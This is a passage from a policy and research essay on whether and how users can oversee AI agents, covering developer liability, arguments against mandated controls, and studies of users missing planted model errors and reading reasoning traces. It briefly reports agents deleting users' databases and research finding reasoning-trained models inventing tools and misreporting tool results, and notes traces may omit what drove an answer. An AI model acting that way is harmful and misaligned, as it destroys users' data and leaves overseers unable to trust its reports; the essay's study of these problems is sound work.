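Features should sometimes reduce a developer's liability, though. Suppose a user reads a clear warning about a particular folder, switches off the block on deleting it, orders the deletion and later regrets doing so. Making the developer pay would be unfair, and might lead it to withdraw settings that experienced users value. The Machinery Regulation's references to "reasonably foreseeable" misuse and human error suggest a limit on when liability should be reduced. Any developer can foresee that a tired person will approve the fortieth prompt of the day without reading it, so that approval should not reduce the developer's liability.

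Cases like Grigorev's are less clear-cut. Fortune notes that some programmers let agents make more decisions alone because it saves time, and a developer can foresee that too. A court would have to decide whether the developer should have made this way of working safer. A liability rule also helps only people who make a claim, and Elish warns that those who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights.

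## The case for leaving user controls to developers' choice

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wants to give adults "a lot of freedom to use AI in the way that they want" and to trust them to be responsible. Maitra and colleagues quote the remark as an example of how AI companies shift responsibility onto users. Others agree with Altman. They think developers should offer whatever controls their customers value, and the law should deal with deception and harm without requiring particular controls.

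Most public arguments for this position come from submissions about narrower rules. In 2026, Colorado invited comments on its laws on chatbots and automated decisions, and NIST, the US standards agency, asked how to secure agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, proposed to treat a model's undisclosed "ideological objectives" as deceptive. Many replies came from trade associations, whose members would pay for any new duty, but civil liberties groups made some of the same arguments.

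Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) urges companies to give users trustworthy information about what an agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it. But it says it is "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns", such as human approval of every action.

### Different users, different controls

OpenAI already lets users change much of how its models behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a few hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply to everyone. Most other behaviour follows defaults. Users can change the tone, ask the model to insult them for fun, and even override the default of objectivity with an explicit instruction.

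How much checking users need may depend on the task. Someone who wants a birthday poem hardly needs a confidence display, while someone moving savings between accounts may want to approve every transfer. A law that set one level of checking for both would either annoy the person who wants a poem or give the person moving money too little control.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, show that users' oversight habits differ with experience. By default, the agent asks users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off manual approval completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in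 when needed. If so, a law that required approval of every action would make experienced users oversee the agent as beginners do.

An interruption rate leaves out the errors users missed, so the data do not show that either group oversees the agent well. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of this work was programming, where people can check the code by running it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower or look different where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

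People can also choose between products. CTA (2026), the consumer technology trade association, told the FTC that consumers should be free to pick systems that favour creativity, humour or opinion over factual accuracy, as long as they have information about each system's purposes and limits. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026) point out that developers already compete on such differences. For example, xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

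These differences are a good reason to make oversight features adjustable, but a weaker reason not to require them by law, because users can only adjust features that exist. Users can often turn off approval prompts they find tiresome, but they cannot create a fuller record of an agent's actions if the developer does not supply one.

### Better users and better models

Another argument is that people will learn when to trust AI, as they did with search engines and autocomplete, so rules based on today's mistakes would become outdated. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls for "Education, not regulation" and wants the government to teach people how to evaluate AI output.

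Mitchell and colleagues reject the comparison with search engines because AI agents take actions. They also cite a growing number of users who report lapses in attention, though people who write about them may not be typical. Their stronger point is that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects on users. Some improvements also make oversight harder. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better made them more likely to make up tools that don't exist or misreport what a tool had returned.

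Adaptation also depends on feedback. Someone whose agent drops a row from a spreadsheet may never find out, and will then trust the agent more next time. Programmers get feedback when their code fails to run, which may be why Claude Code's users seem to adapt. Users in other fields might need oversight features to adapt at all.

A related argument is that users should have less to check as developers get better at making models do what users intend. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude also does some of the checking itself, stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic admits that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

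Mitchell and colleagues answer two versions of this argument. The stronger version, that alignment will make oversight unnecessary, depends on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. The weaker version relies on users to give low ratings during preference training to responses that make oversight harder. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users would do this, because people tend to prefer fluent, confident answers. The researchers would accept preference training as part of the solution only if developers compared users' approvals with an independent measure of how well those users were overseeing the model.

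OpenAI gives two reasons to doubt that more capable models will settle the matter: intelligence alone cannot decide trade-offs between values, and ambiguity does more harm as models act more independently. A model that understands every instruction perfectly could still have to choose between finishing a report on time and rechecking its figures, and only the user knows which matters more.

If models come to need less checking, lawmakers could let the duty lapse. ICLE, a US research centre that applies economics to law, recommends that future AI rules have expiry dates and regular reviews.

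### Rules that come too early

ICLE's main argument is that waiting lets regulators watch what happens and write a better rule later, an advantage economists call option value. A rule made too early may outlast the reasons for it. ICLE cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who found that prescriptive telephone regulation in the 1980s and 1990s delayed digital networks and mobile phones. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) made the case for a pause on AI regulation to a group in the US House of Representatives. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, warned Colorado against technology mandates that would be "outdated before the rules take effect".

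Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts during long tasks. The company therefore gave Claude Code a Plan Mode, which shows the whole plan at the start so that the user can edit and approve it once. A law requiring approval of every action would have kept the prompts that people were ignoring. NetChoice, a technology trade association, similarly argues that duplicate notices "train consumers to ignore notices altogether". CCIA (2025), another such association, objected that a California bill on companion chatbots would require repeated notices and audits at significant cost "without providing meaningful new protections".

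OpenAI provides a second, less worrying example. Its guidance once told models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training. A law requiring this would now be redundant, but it would do little harm.

These examples count against laws that specify a design, but not against laws that set a result and let developers choose how to reach it. Several opponents of mandates say they prefer the latter. CCIA (2026) told NIST that the government should define the safety outcomes it requires and leave building agents to industry. It added that human oversight "must be the fail-safe" for consequential or irreversible actions, such as transferring money. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), companies including Docusign and Intuit also recommended human checks on consequential actions.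 On payments, the disagreement is mostly about whether to make a widely accepted safeguard compulsory.

ICLE's model for delaying regulation, the US law on commercial human spaceflight, also includes duties to users. In 2004, Congress barred regulators for eight years from setting safety rules for these flights unless a serious incident occurred, and it later extended the ban. Operators still had to warn participants of the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain informed consent. A similar law for AI agents would let developers design their own controls but require them to publish how often their agents cause damage. It would also need to define a serious incident, because users whose databases were deleted by agents might argue that one has already occurred.

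The timing argument is stronger against a duty to achieve results that nobody can yet measure. Anthropic says there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare how reliably agents disclose their uncertainty to users. Until one exists, a law requiring "effective" oversight would leave developers guessing what to build.

### The cost to small developers

Legal review, testing and documentation cost about the same whether a company has many customers or few. If a testing programme cost $500,000, a developer with a million users would pay 50 cents per user, and one with 10,000 would pay $50. CTA, most of whose members are startups and small businesses, says unclear standards hit such companies hardest. In *Colorado ADMT Comments*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) warned that small businesses might abandon AI tools or leave Colorado altogether.

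The best-known figures in this debate are a poor guide to the cost of oversight features. ICLE cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over a decade, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. That estimate is for following many conflicting laws, and a single national duty to test a stop button would cost much less.

Making compliance cheaper for small developers would be better than exempting them, because a family that loses its photographs is harmed just as much when the agent came from a startup. CCIA asks the government to support free, open-source testing tools that smaller companies could use. Lawmakers could also limit the duty to agents that can spend money, delete files or send messages, which would exclude a small company's poetry chatbot.

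### Can buyers judge an oversight feature?

The argument from choice assumes that developers with better oversight features will win customers. This is plausible for features whose value users can see, since they notice when prompts are irritating or a stop button does nothing. Customers can also push a developer to fix a model. The Cato Institute describes how OpenAI reworked its earlier model GPT-4o because the company believed the model's flattery unsettled customers and made them trust it less.

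But that flattery was obvious enough for people to object. Many oversight features are valuable because they reveal mistakes users would otherwise miss, and users without such a feature don't know what it would have revealed. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers struggle to judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, because a driver can't easily tell whether the old part needed replacing.

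Competition could favour the worse product. Suppose two agents each make two hidden mistakes in 100 tasks. One keeps a clear record that helps its user find one of them, and the other keeps no record, so its user finds neither. The first user knows their agent makes mistakes, while the second has seen none and may recommend their agent to a friend. Some mistakes show up later, for instance on a card statement, but the user may not connect them with the missing record.

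Developers may also withhold a useful feature because rivals could copy what it reveals or because users would dislike being slowed down.

Large customers are better able to judge. A bank can test its staff with planted errors before it buys an agent, and reviewers could publish similar tests for everyone else. But Anthropic says that companies currently use their own methods to test their agents and that nobody independently verifies the results. A person choosing between two agents at home can therefore compare little besides their advertising and price.

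Developers could be required to disclose information even if they keep control of design. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF oppose making developers describe their ideological aims, but they think requiring factual "model cards", which work like nutrition labels, could be constitutional. They consider today's benchmarks too flawed to make compulsory and suggest using them for now to back up claims that developers already make. For example, a developer that advertises that users are always in control of its agent could be required to show how often users in a test stopped the agent in time.

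### Models whose developers do not control the interface

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Anthropic describes an agent as a model combined with a harness (the instructions and guardrails it works under), tools, and an environment that determines which files and systems it can reach. A developer that publishes weights may supply only the model, in which case someone else decides whether the agent asks before deleting a file, whether users can see its reasoning, and whether there is a stop button.

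A duty to provide user controls would make little sense for a developer that publishes its model's weights. The developer could build a good interface, but it could not make others use it, and anyone with the weights could retrain the model to stop asking questions. If the law held the developer responsible anyway, its safest course would be to stop publishing weights.

The developer could still help by training the model to ask when an instruction is unclear, testing how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and publishing the results with the weights. CCIA agrees that companies and users downstream need clear documentation of a model's safety boundaries. Crenshaw would not hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for how a customer uses it in important decisions if the developer had disclosed what the model can and cannot do, and had not designed or marketed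 it for that use. But a model card helps an ordinary user only if the company that built the app passes on the relevant information.

The duty to provide controls should therefore fall on whoever builds the interface. Two of the trade associations propose a similar principle. NetChoice wants obligations to fall on the company "actually positioned to fulfill them", and CTA would assign responsibility for disclosures to the party best placed to inform users. Applied consistently, the principle does not exempt OpenAI or Anthropic, which build the interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude themselves.

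An obligation to provide user controls is harder to apply to a free interface that volunteers maintain for other people's open-weight models. Its users may need a stop button as much as ChatGPT's users do, but the volunteers earn nothing from them and could not pay for a testing programme. A law could require the volunteers to include only basic controls, such as a working stop button and a prompt before deleting files, and require the expensive testing only of companies that sell agents.

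## How often users notice that a model is wrong

Researchers usually measure how often users notice a model's mistakes by planting errors in its output and counting how many participants catch them. Some studies count an error as caught when the participant fixes it, and others when the participant gives a different answer, so their rates are not directly comparable.

### Hidden mistakes in code

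Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements in the task description, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Each participant did one task of each kind, saw the results, and then did three more.

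Participants fixed the silent defect in 27.8% of first-round tasks and 51.4% of second-round tasks. Nearly everyone did some checking that the study didn't require, so laziness doesn't explain the misses.

| How far participants got with a silent defect | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
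| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge, though the latter was a sensible thing to try, would not necessarily have revealed this. To find the defect, a participant had to enter something like a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the balance wasn't zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant.

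Participants improved in the second round because they made better checks rather than more of them. Some of this improvement may be peculiar to the experiment, since people at work are seldom told partway through the day which tasks they got wrong. One participant, after learning that they had failed a task they felt good about, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

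Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results barely changed this. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative to the researchers. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught it. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

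A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Across the whole study, participants were about as likely to catch a silent defect before their first visible failure as after it.

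Programming skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

These participants resembled ordinary users in that nobody had appointed them to supervise an AI system, but they could read the agent's work, which someone asking a chatbot about a lease or a rash often can't. Detection rates also varied widely with the defect, from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so a developer could advertise a high rate by choosing easy errors.

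### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. They didn't know that the researchers had instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short rationale. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

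In one laboratory experiment, 359 people answered seven questions each. Those without a chatbot got 45.8% right. Those who had one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, even though about half its answers were wrong.

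The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's effect. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong. People also chose when to consult it, possibly on the questions they found hardest. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because the researchers randomly assigned who had the chatbot and when it would be wrong. On that measure, having a faulty chatbot available turned about one answer in seven from right to wrong.

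*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used more everyday tasks than puzzles. With a chatbot's help, 77 people from two universities ranked survival equipment, summarised a science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's answers contained plausible errors, such as wrong admission prices, and the researchers had instructed it to defend them.

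In the trip-planning task, people who let more errors through typically pasted long passages five or six times a minute without editing them. People who let fewer through pasted less and often revised what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task closely before using the chatbot, and several said they already had a rough idea of what they wanted. This correlation may only mean that careful people both read first and catch more errors. In the ranking task, a few participants hesitated, questioned the chatbot, and then accepted its answer. Users who ask a model to justify its own mistake may feel that they have checked the answer.

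In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

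When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, a worse result than that of people without them. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people without them.

Much of this gap has nothing to do with noticing errors. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. But users were also only slightly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the model's suggestions. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct.

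Several users steered the conversation away from a model's mistake, and one appears to have held back a detail to test the model's suggestions against it. Others had little chance of managing a model's errors. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The person told to lie down had no way of knowing about the other answer.

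The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Higher exam scores would not show this, because Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare.

### Whether professionals do better

Doctors should be better placed than patients to spot bad medical advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 study by Qazi and colleagues, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the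 six recommendations.

Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The second group's averages appear to include three cases where the advice was sound. If the errors planted in the other three cases did not lower scores in these, the drop in the cases with errors was about twice the average drop.

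The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from flawed advice from ChatGPT. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so it is also unclear whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

If trained physicians miss errors in their own field, a patient with the same question is unlikely to catch them.

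### Why people check reliable systems less

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an earlier version of this psychological problem among people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge gives two reasons why operators monitor automated systems poorly. First, research on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The second reason resembles Green's objection to government algorithms. Operators have what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", checking a computer that the company installed to make better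 decisions than they can. They can't follow every decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Reliability also discourages chatbot users from checking, even though they aren't watching a dial for hours. Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes. A user who checks every answer spends 50 minutes for each mistake they find if the model is wrong once in 10 answers, and almost 17 hours if it is wrong once in 200. Most people would sensibly stop checking. One of 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described doing so: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

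Harm can fall even if users check less, as long as the model makes few enough mistakes. If a model makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers and its user catches half, the user misses five. If a better model makes one mistake in 100 and its user never checks, the user misses only one. The better model is still safer, unless its reliability leads people to give it work where a single mistake does far more harm. For example, someone who has watched an agent rename files correctly for a month may give it free access to the company's database.

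Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Participants in the coding study readily spotted faulty code when the checks failed and a comment explained why. Language models often make errors that are not obvious, such as inventing references. A developer could help users more by automatically testing whether each cited article exists, and marking the ones that don't, than by telling users to be careful.

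Bainbridge also warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The same problem applies to the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, at least in everyday use. Revealing each error straight afterwards might preserve trust, but a user who only wanted to book a hotel would still have reason to be annoyed. Planting errors in tests before release avoids the problem.

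### Whether using AI erodes the skill to check it

Skills fade when people don't use them. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator usually has to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal. She reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

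The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies this reasoning to AI. It asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them would lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. It recommends that people in such jobs regularly practise without AI, the way pilots must practise flying without autopilot. The argument is plausible, but the article's figures measure how fast AI has improved and how often people defer to automation, not whether their skills decline.

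More direct evidence comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite work by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggesting that physicians who repeatedly defer to AI recommendations during endoscopy could become worse at diagnosis without AI. These physicians were specialists who already had diagnostic skills.

The evidence on ordinary users is limited. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Yet in the experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did. If heavy use quickly destroyed the skill, the experiment might have shown a difference. But the study had only 36 participants and followed nobody over time, and the frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with.

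Many users, though, never had the skill. An agent lets someone who has never studied accounting produce a set of accounts. Practice sessions can't maintain a skill that a user never learned, and someone who turned to the agent to avoid learning accounting is unlikely to learn it to check the agent's work.

### What makes people check more

One approach, called a cognitive forcing function, makes people think before they can accept an answer. In an early test, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. The analysis included 199 online participants. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these at once. Others saw them only after making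 their own choice, which they could then revise, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs reversed a little under half of the loss in accuracy caused by the AI's wrong suggestions.

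Making people commit to an answer first was not clearly better than making them wait or click. Over all the questions, including those the AI got right, participants did about equally well with the forcing designs and with immediate suggestions, and better with either than with no AI. They rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions. The forcing designs had a greater benefit for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

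Later tests have had mixed results. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people suggested answers with only part of the explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance when 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and again when 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, such people also answered fewer questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong.

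*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested designs that suit today's products better. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews with 12 people, however, users found the what-if questions more helpful.

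That mismatch is a problem for the view that developers should offer whatever controls their customers value, because customers might prefer the less effective of the two designs.

Nobody knows whether the benefits last. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mainly evaluated these designs within single sessions. A question about assumptions might be useful at first but become an obstacle to click past within a few days, as repeated approval prompts did for some users of Claude Code.

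A second approach is to reward people for being right and tell them when they are wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some were told immediately whether each of their answers was right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct one. They still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% for everyone else. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both the payments and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

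Instant feedback is hard to provide outside a laboratory, because a product that could detect a wrong answer straight away could also correct it. Delayed feedback is more realistic. A developer could tell users when a source they relied on turns out not to exist, or show them which files they had to restore after an agent's work.

Giving people more time may help them notice a model's errors less than one would expect. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% when people answered without a chatbot. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

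Making answers easier to check looks more promising. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim meets that condition better than a link to a 90-page report.

Educating users, which the Cato Institute prefers to regulation, is supported by less evidence than its popularity suggests. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had learned to evaluate AI output and still followed bad advice. In the coding study, knowledge of programming helped, but familiarity with agents did not. Perhaps people need to know the subject more than they need to know about AI. If so, a general AI course for the public would do little to help someone judge a model's advice about a rash. No trial has compared teaching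 people the subject with teaching them about AI.

These results on errors of fact and logic mostly support the second position, that safety should not depend on users. Participants missed many planted errors even when they had some training, were paid for accuracy or had just failed a task. The results also give the first position some support, because certain designs helped people catch more errors, though only testing on users could reveal which ones. They support the third position least, because users were confident when they were wrong and did not reliably prefer the designs that worked.

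The experiments provide little evidence on how often users notice errors in their own work. Participants looked for mistakes in tasks that researchers had set, but the best argument for equipping users is that only they know what they wanted. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign oversight features to people using current agents on their own work and follow them for several months. They would need to count the errors that users caught and missed, including departures from what the user wanted, and test how well people could do the work unaided before and after the study.

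## Whether seeing a model's reasoning helps users

Users who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice a step in the reasoning that doesn't follow, or an assumption that doesn't fit their situation. Developers can make this possible by showing users a reasoning trace or a summary of one. This helps only if users do notice such flaws, and if the text accurately describes how the model produced the answer.

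### Whether readers spot flawed reasoning

For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw a picture and description of one social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers started with chains of reasoning they had checked for errors. They left some unchanged and altered others by removing an important step (an omission), adding a contradiction or inventing a detail (a hallucination).

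Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of the chains with contradictions and 66.3% of those with hallucinations, but in only 39.4% of those with omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean chains. To catch an omission, readers have to notice that something is missing rather than object to a sentence in front of them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, so some of the unflagged omissions may not have been oversights. But omissions were also the most common error when six models produced their own reasoning about 200 such situations.

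People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read error-free reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who flagged the error trusted it less (1.99). This doesn't prove that noticing the error lowered their trust, because people who already distrusted the model may have looked harder for mistakes.

The researchers also varied the tone by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants flagged an error in 50.4% of reasoning chains with hedged wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording, and the effect was strongest for omissions. Their trust hardly changed. A developer could therefore make flaws harder to notice just by making its summaries sound confident, and a survey of users' trust would not reveal the problem.

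These rates could be higher or lower in everyday use. The researchers asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error, a question ChatGPT users aren't normally asked. But they also chose moral questions as an especially hard test, because readers can't look up the right answer. Someone reading a model's reasoning about train times might do better.

### How often a reader's suspicion would be right

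A user who flags a flaw may be wrong, and how often depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a user reads 1,000 chains of reasoning, of which 100 have an omission and 900 have no flaws, and flags errors at the rates that Park and colleagues found.

- Of the 100 chains with an omission, the user flags 39.4% (about 39).
- Of the 900 clean chains, the user flags 15.5% (about 140).
- The user therefore flags about 179 chains and is right about 39 of them, or 22%.

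A flag more than doubles the chance that a chain has an omission, from 10% to 22%, but a user who investigated every flag would find nothing wrong almost four times in five. Finding no fault is even less informative, since it lowers the chance of an omission only from 10% to about 7%.

If half the chains had an omission, 72% of the user's flags would be right. Reading the reasoning therefore becomes less informative as the model improves. The share of flawed chains will vary with the model and the task. The rate of false alarms may also be lower outside moral questions, since some participants may have flagged sound moral reasoning because they disliked the verdict.

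An automated checker could read every chain. When Park and colleagues gave a model a list of error types to look for, it caught 79% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean chains. In the same illustration, 31% of its flags would be correct. When they told it to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% but flagged half the clean chains, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. Such a checker could save users work, but if a product showed them every flag, most would be false alarms.

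### The formats people prefer

Developers can also change how they lay out the reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. They chose arithmetic, logic and factual research problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, and planted one error in some of the texts.

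| Format | Chose it as their favourite | False alarms on correct text | Found the step with the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The majority result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

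Participants preferred formats with more visible structure, but plain text helped them more. Their preference was clearer when the researchers asked about confidence in making a decision. Thirty-one of the 50 chose the plan or the smaller problems, and only four chose plain text.

The study was small, though. Each participant checked one text per format, some correct and some faulty, so each error rate comes from roughly 25 judgements. The gap in false alarms between plain text and smaller problems is about three people. Participants also located errors almost equally well in those two formats, and the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the formats. There is stronger evidence that people located errors far more often in plain text than in a plan followed by a solution.

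A developer that picked the format customers said they liked would probably have picked the plan. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar mismatch with what-if questions.

Neither study shows that people make better decisions when they see reasoning than when they see only an answer. Park and colleagues showed reasoning to every participant. Lim and colleagues included direct answers, but acknowledge that their error-finding task doesn't suit answers with so little reasoning to inspect. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) cites research in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones more persuasive.

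Both studies also leave out what may be the best use of a trace, showing that the model has misunderstood the request. Conklin and North give the example of a user asking for the "brother animal of a fox". The trace describes the question as ambiguous and includes the possibility that it refers to a children's book. In the workspace they propose, the user could mark that passage, confirm that the animal is from a children's book, and get a new answer. The user could do this without knowing any zoology, because they only need to know what they meant. Conklin and North have built a prototype for reading and navigating traces, but not yet the part that lets users' edits change later answers.

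### Whether the trace reports what produced the answer

A reasoning trace can mislead even a careful reader if it leaves out what drove the answer. The user's request stays in the model's input while the model generates its answer, so something in the request can influence the answer directly without appearing in the reasoning.

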